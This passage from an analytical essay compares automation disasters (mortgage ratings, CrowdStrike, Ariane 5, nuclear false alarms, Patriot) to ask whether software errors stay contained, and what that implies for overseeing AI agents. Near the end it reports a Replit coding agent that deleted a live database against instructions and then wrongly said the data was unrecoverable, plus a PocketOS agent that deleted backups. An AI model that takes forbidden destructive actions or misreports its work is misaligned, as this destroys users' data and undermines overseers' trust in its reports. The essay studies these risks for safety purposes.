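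Many investors also relied on the same models, so an error in a rating could affect everyone who bought the security, while a careless analyst at one bank might misjudge only that bank's investments. Where rules restricted managers to investment-grade securities, the rating served as permission to buy, often with little further examination. Before the boom, the usual buyers of mezzanine tranches had studied the underlying mortgages very carefully. CDOs bought so many of these tranches that they displaced those buyers, and the market lost an independent check similar to the one AECL removed from the Therac-25.

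Value-at-risk could spread errors in a similar way. Regulators based the capital that banks had to hold against trading losses on the banks' own value-at-risk models, which could use as little as one year of past data. Banks could also estimate a ten-day loss by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten (about 3.2), which assumes that one bad day does not make another more likely.

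Suppose a bank's holdings are exactly at a value-at-risk limit of $100 million when price swings double in size. The same holdings now have a value-at-risk of $200 million, so the bank has to sell half of them. If many banks follow the same rule, their sales push prices down and widen the swings further. In the flash crash, trading firms caused a similar problem when they all paused at once.

The models could give absurd results. In 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row, according to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*. The head of JPMorgan's chief investment office later called one day's loss an eight-standard-deviation event, which on a bell curve should happen once in several trillion years. It is more sensible to conclude that the bell curve was wrong than that the banks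 were unlucky. Banks and regulators still use value-at-risk. In 2025 the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital after a volatile spring in which losses at large US banks exceeded their value-at-risk unusually often, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

### What the modellers already knew

The failure is easier to call an honest error if the people involved believed the model, but many did not. Before the crisis began, MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight specialists who build financial models. Of the five who gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, four criticized it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it but accepted that it tends to underestimate extreme events.

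They had also seen it fail in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade and some hedge funds and banks lost heavily on CDO trades. On some days no correlation value could make the standard models match market prices, but banks went on using them.

Pay was one reason banks kept using the same model. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million that is worth $95 million. If the bank records the $5 million profit immediately, it all counts towards that year's bonus, but if the bank spreads the profit over ten years, only $500,000 does. Auditors were more willing to accept immediate profits if the bank had valued the deal with the model that everyone else used. A specialist who invented a better model would have had trouble using it, because other banks still set prices with the old one and trades better protected by the new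 one could lose money for years.

Other people exploited the rating models deliberately. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still give a CDO large enough AAA tranches. High yields usually mean high risk, so such a program tends to select the securities whose risk the rating model underestimates most. This made the model less accurate the more people used it. Deliberate exploitation also makes the losses harder to describe as an accident, even though nobody involved wanted a crisis.

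MacKenzie and Spears reject Salmon's focus on Li's formula. The rating agencies had only partly adopted Li's version by the time of the crisis, and the traders who used the most elaborate copula models mostly traded corporate debt. Those traders lost a great deal, but less than the $20 billion to $50 billion it would have taken to destroy a large bank. Goldman Sachs, which based its mortgage CDO models partly on market prices rather than past defaults, began to leave the subprime market in late 2006 and to bet against it. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that its modelling may be part of the reason. If so, the modelling helped Goldman protect itself but did not correct the ratings everyone else was using.

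### Three official explanations

The ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could not agree on what caused the crisis, and their report was really three reports, as the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, points out.

The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and corporate governance, excessive borrowing and breaches of ethics. They called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as quoted in HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. But they also described lenders who made loans without caring whether borrowers could pay, and no correlation estimate could have made those loans sound. In 2005, 68% of the adjustable-rate loans with flexible payments that Countrywide and Washington Mutual made required little or no documentation, according to PBS's *Financial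 crisis commission strikes some common ground*.

Three Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, objected that their colleagues had blamed the crisis on too many things. "Not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis," they wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. Their *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* lists ten essential causes, including the credit and housing bubbles, the conversion of bad mortgages into "toxic" securities, large bets by banks, and a panic.

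The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. He complained in *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011) that the majority had produced a narrative without explaining what caused the crisis.

The commissioners split along party lines, so their disagreement is partly political. Still, none of their three explanations makes a faulty model the main cause.

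Borrowing and panic help explain how losses on mortgages became a crisis of trillions of dollars. If a bank owns $100 of assets and has borrowed $97 to buy them, a 3% fall in their value wipes out its owners' money. Lenders who fear this may refuse to renew their loans. The bank then has to sell good assets as well as bad ones, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks. The $115 billion that the four companies lost on mortgage CDOs is less than 12% of even $1 trillion. Other firms lost money on the same securities, but much of the remaining damage must have come from borrowing and panic, the fall in house prices itself, and the recession.

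### A contributing error

The answer depends on how much of the chain one counts:

| What counts as the error | Case | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in code or a spreadsheet | JPMorgan, 2012 | Part of $6 billion |
| A wrong model that people relied on without checking | Mortgage CDOs | A large part of $115 billion at four companies |
| Everything that followed | The 2008 crisis | Trillions of dollars |

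The middle row is the most defensible. The rating agencies' models greatly underestimated the risk of mortgage CDOs, and many investors bought these securities because of the ratings. This case meets the first two conditions for an automation error reasonably well, although people on rating committees approved the ratings and some banks exploited the models' weaknesses. It does not meet the third condition for the crisis as a whole, because careless lending, heavy borrowing and panic could have caused a severe crisis even with better models.

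This treats 2008 more strictly than the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm failure was also only one of several causes, yet nobody subtracts the share of the $10 billion due to untrimmed trees, so the blackout's full cost overstates the damage done by software too. But the blackout spread mostly through relays that acted automatically within seconds, while the financial crisis spread over many months through decisions by lenders, investors and governments, who had time to choose differently.

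The trillions are therefore best treated as an upper limit on the harm to which a shared modelling error contributed, not as a measure of the harm it caused. Even the narrower figure is more than ten times the highest estimate for the blackout, and the harm reached that size even though the models could not buy or sell anything themselves.

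## What stopped past disasters from growing

Errors in mortgage ratings misled investors for years, while a five-second pause was enough to steady the futures market in the flash crash. The table compares how these and the other main accidents ended, including the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

| Case | Harm | How long it lasted | Who or what noticed | What stopped it | What people could reverse |
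|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Six overdoses, three of them fatal | 19 months | An operator and a physicist at one hospital | An end to routine use, then repairs and a radiation monitor | Nothing |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | One rocket | About 3 seconds | The guidance units, which shut down | Self-destruction | Nothing |
| Horizon, 1999–2015 | More than 900 convictions | 16 years | People who ran post offices | An end to prosecutions; a court confirmed the defects in 2019 | Most convictions, but not years in prison |
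| Mortgage CDOs, to 2008 | $115 billion lost at four companies | Several years | Some modellers and banks | Heavy losses, then public rescues | Little |
| Blackout, 2003 | Power cuts in an area of 50 million people | Up to four days in the US | A neighbouring company, then FirstEnergy's operators | Relays that split the grid | The power supply, but not the deaths |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Thousands of trades at absurd prices | 36 minutes | The exchange's computers | A five-second pause | Most of the fall and the worst trades |
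| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | 45 minutes | Staff | Staff, who stopped the router | The unwanted positions, at a loss |
| MiDAS, 2013–15 | About 50,000 people accused of fraud | 22 months | Claimants | The agency, which stopped using it to decide cases | About 70% of the findings reviewed |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | About 433,000 people charged unlawfully | More than four years | Recipients, lawyers and tribunals | The government, after legal advice | 94% of the money collected, by 2021 |
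| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths on board | 135 days from first crash to US grounding | Investigators and regulators | The grounding | Nothing |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million crashed computers | 78 minutes, then ten days of repairs | Crashing computers | Withdrawal of the update | About 99% of the computers |
| Bithumb, 2026 | 620,000 bitcoins credited by mistake | 35 minutes | The exchange | Blocked accounts | 99.7% of the coins |

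### What each kind of containment needs

Containment means anything that stops an error from spreading or reverses its effects. These accidents involved eight kinds, and each depends on different conditions.

| Kind | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A Therac-25 could treat only one patient at a time | Few machines, and harm that cannot spread between them |
| Independent interlocks | The Therac-20's protective circuits | A sensor that does not share the main system's faults |
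| Automatic pauses | The five-second halt in futures trading | A measurable sign of trouble, and an activity that can safely wait |
| Separation of parts | The relays that cut off the Northeast in 2003 | Parts that can survive alone |
| Withdrawal of a product | The 737 MAX grounding | A visible failure, someone with the authority to act, and a substitute |
| Finite money | The $2 million ceiling at Knight, had it worked | A connection that blocks further spending |
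| Reversal | Bithumb's cancelled credits | Good records, and harm that a correction can undo |
| Courts | The Horizon ruling of 2019 | Evidence, money for lawyers, and years to wait |

Only physical limits stop an error from growing even if nobody detects it. Finite money often doesn't, because a program can keep spending after its owner is effectively bankrupt. Pausing works for share trading because investors can wait 15 minutes, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while engineers look for a fault.

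Reversals and court rulings mostly repair harm rather than prevent it. They can still limit the total harm if a correction in one case leads officials to stop the practice. In Australia, officials continued Robodebt despite the tribunal's early rulings against it.

### How stock exchanges pause trading

The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. US exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall. The exchanges have had to redesign these rules repeatedly, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes.

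The exchanges first set the triggers for trading halts as point drops in the Dow. By the first halt, in October 1997, share prices had risen so much that the 350-point trigger amounted to a fall of only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow fell another 200 points, and the market closed for the day. Regulators judged the triggers far too low, and in 1998 the exchanges raised the first one to 10%.

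The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash, which was too little to trigger the first market-wide trading halt. A larger fall would not have triggered it either, because the rules did not allow that halt after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. Since 2012 the triggers have been one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes and the third for the rest of the day.

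Exchanges also introduced price bands for individual shares in 2013. For a large company's shares during most of the day, they work as follows:

1. A computer averages the prices of trades over the previous five minutes. Suppose the result is $40.
2. Exchanges block trades more than 5% away from that average, so the share can trade only between $38 and $42.
3. If the price stays stuck at one of these limits for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for at least five minutes.
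4. Trading restarts with an auction.

The 15 seconds give buyers time to return after a brief gap in buying. The bands replaced a simpler system of pauses, and it is unclear whether they improved on it. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found no overall reduction in cancelled trades, which they used to measure trades at clearly mistaken prices. The measure is rough because people also cancel trades for other reasons.

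### August 2015, when pauses got in the way

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in markets abroad, investors flooded US exchanges with sell orders. The price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange. Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds and similar products, which hold a collection of investments but trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 such funds.

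A fund that holds US shares normally trades close to their combined value, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, the firms often could not see current prices for the shares. By 9:40, ten minutes after the scheduled start of trading, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 54% of its securities, and pauses stopped trading in others. The firms became less willing to buy the funds, and the funds' prices fell well below the value of the shares they held.

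The bands also made it easier for prices to fall than to recover. They were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of trading, so the price of a large fund could drop 10%, from $40 to $36, without a pause. After 9:45 the limit was 5%, so trading could pause at $37.80 and again at $39.69 as the price recovered, if trading restarted each time at the price where it had stopped. More than 60% of the day's pauses followed a rise in price.

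Other safeguards removed buyers when the market needed them. Some trading programs probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut themselves down, as many had in the flash crash. Others reached the risk limits that brokers had to set under the rule the SEC fined Knight for breaking in 2013. The firm could not buy more until staff overrode the limits by hand. These limits were a sensible defence against another failure like Knight's, but many of the extreme prices that morning were real.

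ICI, a trade association for investment funds, argued that the pauses had worked and that the wider trading rules were at fault. The regulator's staff partly blamed NYSE Arca, the main exchange for such funds. They found that its limits on reopening prices had slowed the recovery and may have caused further pauses, FA Magazine reported. Both explanations can be true, because a pause can prevent a bad trade in one fund while making others harder to value. In January 2017 the SEC approved new rules for restarting trading after a pause, according to Markets Media.

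### March 2020, when the whole market stopped

The S&P 500 fell far enough to halt the entire market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening. The MWCB Working Group, which included exchanges and large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then changed less from second to second.

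The MWCB Working Group also looked for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help cause it. Some observers had seen signs of this in China. In the United States, the index kept falling after each halt, to daily lows between 8% and 12.2%, but never reached the second trigger at 13%. The group took this as evidence against a magnet effect at either level. However, four days are a small sample, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. The group was also judging rules that its own members operated or traded under.

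Unlike the pauses of August 2015, the market-wide halts stopped all shares together, so traders did not have to value a fund while half its holdings were frozen. But CME Group halted its futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

The 15-minute stock trading halts in March 2020 are better evidence that a halt can work smoothly than that it can contain a software error. Share prices were falling because of the pandemic, so there was no faulty program to find while trading was stopped.

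### CrowdStrike's missing stages

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes of 19 July 2024 to a counting mistake.

In February 2024 the company added a feature for detecting a new kind of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information to examine, but the program supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every detection rule accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never looked it up. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value for that item. The program tried to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

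Neither the tests nor customers exposed this latent fault, because the rules in both cases accepted anything in the 21st position. A separate checking program also assumed that 21 items would be available, so it approved the new rule. Four earlier rules had worked normally, which made the company overconfident in the feature.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. It classed the rules as data, not code, although they could change what the code did. Customers who had chosen an older version could still receive the faulty rule.

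CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the rule crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024), but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more (PYMNTS, *Trending*), and hospitals cancelled operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion, as quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

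Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair the others. Many of those could not restart properly to download a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told Congress that the company introduced automated repairs only on 22 July, and that about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July (Meyers (2024), *Testimony of Adam Meyers*).

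Withdrawing the rule faster would have helped less than releasing it gradually. If the crashes had been spread evenly over the 78 minutes, withdrawing the rule after ten minutes would still have left about 1.1 million broken computers. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the machines that crashed and then waited, the same 78-minute response would have left 85,000. Gradual release means that some customers wait longer for protection against new attacks, but CrowdStrike accepted that delay after the crash and now releases its rules this way.

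### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 39 seconds later. It carried two units that measured its position and movement, both running the same software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the reserve.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

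1. A routine in each unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to store it in 16 bits, which can hold values only up to 32,767.
2. The number was too large, and the reserve unit shut down.
3. The active unit shut down for the same reason no more than 72 thousandths of a second later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
4. The active unit sent out an error message, which the main computer read as flight data.
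5. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

Ariane's designers had prepared for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down a broken unit and use its twin. If each unit fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in a million. But if the same flight data makes both units fail, the spare adds no protection. The rating agencies made a similar mistake when they underestimated how often mortgages would default together.

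The failed routine was useless after lift-off. The designers had kept it from Ariane 4, which accelerated more slowly and on which the number had always been small enough to fit. As with the Therac-25, software with a good record failed in a new machine. The designers had identified seven values that might be too large and protected four of them, partly to limit the load on the processor. They had not tested the units with Ariane 5's planned flight path, although a ground simulation could have exposed the fault.

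The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that neither of the rocket's inertial reference units was physically broken, and suggested that they could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of shutting down. FirstEnergy's backup alarm server failed in much the same way in 2003, when it took over a program that had already stalled. The "shields" that Shah and colleagues propose for AI could also share a fault with the system they check, since a shield built from the same model may miss the same mistakes.

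One safeguard on the rocket, the self-destruct system, did work. When the boosters tore away from the main stage, the broken links triggered it without any need for correct flight data. The debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna near the launch pad.

### Safeguards that came after the accident

Engineers and regulators added many of these protections only after a disaster showed the need for them. Exchanges created circuit breakers after the 1987 crash and price bands after the flash crash. AECL fitted its radiation monitor after patients died, and CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages after 8.5 million computers failed.

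Safeguards such as automatic load shedding protect better against a repeat of a past failure than against a new kind. Load shedding helped parts of the Northeast in 2003 but might have worsened Spain's blackout in 2025.

A disaster can happen again if only one organisation learns from it. In 2007 the security company Symantec released an update that crashed Windows computers, as CrowdStrike later did. Representative Eric Swalwell said at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that Symantec then began to release updates gradually, built a way to return a computer automatically to a working state, and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike adopted gradual release for its detection rules 17 years later. Airlines and regulators routinely share accident reports, an advantage that the software industry often lacks.

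A list of disasters makes safeguards look worse than they are, because successes like those of the Therac-20's interlocks rarely lead to an inquiry.

### Which safeguards depend on human speed

Interlocks, automatic pauses and grid relays can act in seconds or less. People needed 45 minutes to stop Knight's router and more than four years to stop Robodebt. Withdrawing a system, reversing its actions and challenging it in court all depend on people, so these remedies become less useful as systems get faster.

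Automatic safeguards still depend on human foresight, because someone has to choose what they measure and when they act. For example, the trigger set at a 10% fall did not activate in a 9% crash. The most adaptable safeguards, such as AECL's radiation monitor and the futures exchange's pause, measure the harm or something close to it, so they can work against causes that nobody predicted.

Robodebt's computers recorded every wrong demand as money owed, and no instrument can detect a false debt. Officials could still have released the scheme in stages. If they had checked the first 1,000 demands against payslips before sending more, they would almost certainly have found the problem, because at most one recipient in ten had a stable income. Even then, they might have continued the scheme, as they did after the tribunal's rulings.

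## How much power machines had been given

These accidents may have stayed limited because safeguards worked, or because nobody had connected the faulty systems to anything more dangerous. According to the limited-delegation reply, the second explanation is more likely. If that is right, errors should do the least damage where machines have little power, and where an error could have led to enormous harm, the record should include near misses in which a person prevented it.

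Most of the accidents fit the first prediction. A Therac-25 could injure one patient at a time, while Knight's router could trade billions of dollars of shares. FirstEnergy's alarm program and the rating models behind mortgage CDOs fit it badly, because they controlled nothing directly but still contributed to the most expensive losses in the record. The reply therefore holds only if a machine's power includes its influence over people who trust its output.

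### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

The computers that warned the United States and the Soviet Union of missile attacks are the best test of the second prediction, because a nuclear war could reach Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. US warnings passed through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado that analysed satellite and radar data. NORAD sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

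| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | Soviet Union |
| What the machine reported | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Five missiles |
| Cause | Test data on a live display | A faulty chip | Software that misread a satellite signal |
| Who checked | Officers at several command posts | Officers at several command posts | Stanislav Petrov and his crew |
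| What they checked against | Satellites and radars | Satellites, radars and one another's displays | The satellites' pictures |
| Most serious response | Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane took off in the Pacific | The alarm apparently reached the General Staff |

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that a simulated attack had appeared on NORAD's live display. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false. But satellites and some radars also sent their data straight to the other command posts, where officers saw within a minute that the sensors were working normally and had detected no missiles. Senior officers held an emergency conference and dismissed the warning less than six minutes after it began.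 Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. By contrast, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that data from software for testing NORAD's computers reached the live display in a way nobody could explain, and that newspapers distorted this when they reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

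The June 1980 alarm came from a routine test of the lines between command posts. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD had no display of what it was sending, and its own screens showed no attack.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes how Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, and soon 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews received orders to start their engines. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

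In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that officers at every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because only trained people could order a response. They were less sure that the same people could have handled a real attack that began amid false data.

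NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned. Engineers had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error immediately, and bomber crews started their engines a second time.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 3,850 conferences about odd signals between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. Most were routine, and 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Four led to a conference of more senior officers, and none led to the final kind, which would have included the president.

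One alarm may have come within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that an aide telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but the hour and the larger number better fit the alarm of June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m.

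The Soviet alarm of 1983 came from a satellite system that had entered service only nine months earlier. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a computer reported one launch from the United States, then several more, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov, the duty officer, had his crew check the equipment and the software, and they found no fault. But the satellites' pictures did not confirm a launch, so he reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also reasoned that a real US attack would involve far more than five missiles. An official investigation reportedly blamed software that processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

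### How close the alarms came to a launch

Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks Petrov made the right call but that a launch was extremely unlikely anyway. Officers at higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the country's leaders issued a preliminary command. Even after that, Soviet procedure was to wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

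In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and likewise found none that came very close. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues instead that the world has been lucky and that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying procedure.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the US alarms could have gone much worse during a crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Such an overlap was plausible. On 15 March 1980, 80 days before the chip alarm, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in an exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. If the launch and the alarm had coincided, the officers would have lost their best evidence that the warning was false.

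Podvig and Tertrais have the stronger case about the alarms as they happened, because several more people would have had to make the same mistake before anyone launched a missile. But the other evidence was clear in all three alarms, so they are weak evidence of how officers would behave if it were unclear.

The near misses fit the limited-delegation reply, but they also fit the locality argument, since people noticed each error within minutes and stopped it. The two views differ on what would have happened without those people. If a computer had controlled US missiles and acted on NORAD's display alone, the simulated attack of 1979 could have started a nuclear war. If the computer had also required the satellites and radars to agree, it would not have launched in 1979 or 1980.

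Independent sensors therefore protected the world at least as much as human judgement did, and a machine could have made the same comparison. People were more useful where nobody had written a rule. Petrov, for example, had to decide how to interpret a computer report of five missiles when he would have expected hundreds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of Patriot air defence batteries had far less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one battery shot down the British Tornado, and ten days later another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The two mistakes killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. In Scharre's terms, the crews were on the loop, or in it for only a few seconds.

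A person stood between the machine and the harm in both settings, but only the officers handling nuclear warnings had a good chance to overrule the machine's output. They had several minutes and a second source of data, and their first steps, such as having bomber crews start their engines, were easy to reverse. A Patriot operator who believed a missile was approaching had seconds, relied mostly on the system's own identification of the target, and could not undo the harm once an interceptor had hit an aircraft.

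*Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, traces part of the problem to decisions made long before the war. Contractors developed the Patriot's software in a fixed sequence that gave soldiers little chance to comment until late, when changes were expensive. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, recalled an early control screen so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army put the screen into service anyway. On this view, adding a human operator does little good unless designers give that person a usable way to understand and overrule the system.

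The Patriot also illustrates why armies delegate to machines. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Technicians knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long. Software caused this failure, but a crew that waits too long for certainty can also fail to stop a missile.

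### Whether people will go on withholding power

Defenders of the locality argument can respond that people deliberately kept machines away from nuclear launches because they knew machines make mistakes. If people always delegate less when the stakes are higher, limited delegation is a lasting safeguard, and the past record is a fair guide to the future.

Podvig reports that designers of the Soviet command system required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Soviet planners also considered launching missiles on a warning alone, but chose to rely on retaliation after an attack. In the 1980s officials discussed a system, often called the Dead Hand, in which a reserve command post would automatically order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the system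 never operated that way.

Individual officers were cautious too. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

Podvig thinks operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. If people check a machine because it often fails, they may check it less as it improves.

Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1 of every 100 decisions and its operator catches 90% of the mistakes, so 1 harmful mistake gets through per 1,000 decisions. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, but the operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 10% of them. The rate of harmful mistakes falls only from 1 to 0.9 per 1,000 decisions. If the organisation also uses the better system for ten times as many decisions, the number of harmful mistakes rises ninefold. These figures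 are invented, but the Patriot crews' trust in their software shows that the problem is real.

Fear of an enemy can also persuade people to give up time they could use for checking. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that US safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted the option of launching missiles while an attack was under way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little. Soviet planners showed restraint partly because they feared error, but also because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for a considered decision and they expected many of their own missiles to survive a first strike. People may be less patient where acting fast brings a clear advantage.

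### What AI agents may do without approval

Few organisations surround an AI agent with anything like these procedures. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent could change the application's live database, and it deleted the contents even though Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The deleted data included records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

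PocketOS had a harder recovery because its agent could also delete the backups. The two agents made much the same mistake, and the damage depended heavily on whether a good copy existed where the agent could not delete it. As in the nuclear alarms, the protection came from something independent of the machine that failed.

These losses were small, but they happened where people had given a machine direct power over something valuable, and no one approved the step that caused the loss. They fit the limited-delegation reply well. A business that lets an agent control its only records risks losing all of them, and only the size of the business limits the loss.

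Users readily hand over this power, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they do so more often as they gain experience. The reason is that approving every action takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds examining each one, the person needs almost three hours a day.

If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible is right, only eight of the 1,000 would need careful review, which a person could do in under two minutes. But they are hard to identify in advance. A command to delete a database looks the same whether the database is a test copy or the only one, and an agent that mistakes the only copy for a test copy will not request approval. A fixed rule that blocks deletion in live systems avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent identifying the database correctly.

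Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers, many of them programmers, who are used to undoing mistakes. The figures do not measure how much authority agents have in hospitals, banks or power companies, where larger errors are possible.

Those institutions may move slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, a hospital or grid operator will probably take years to let agents act alone, which will give it time to learn from smaller accidents elsewhere. This is the most realistic argument that delegation will stay limited.

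The slowness of institutions offers less protection when power is delegated without an organisation's decision. An individual employee can give an agent access to a company's live systems in a few minutes, and can stop reading the agent's requests for approval without telling anyone. The protection also lasts only while institutions remain slow. A utility that spends ten years carefully introducing agents may end up giving them as much power as one that does so in ten months, and by then its engineers may have had little recent practice at overruling them.

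## Whether software bugs differ in kind from goal-directed failures

Engineers will find it much harder to overrule a machine that works against them, which no machine in the past disasters did. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop the router because they could not find the fault, and the router did nothing to block them. Carlsmith relies on this difference to explain why he expects limited harm from systems that do not seek power, and he illustrates the difference with an AI system that runs an electrical grid.

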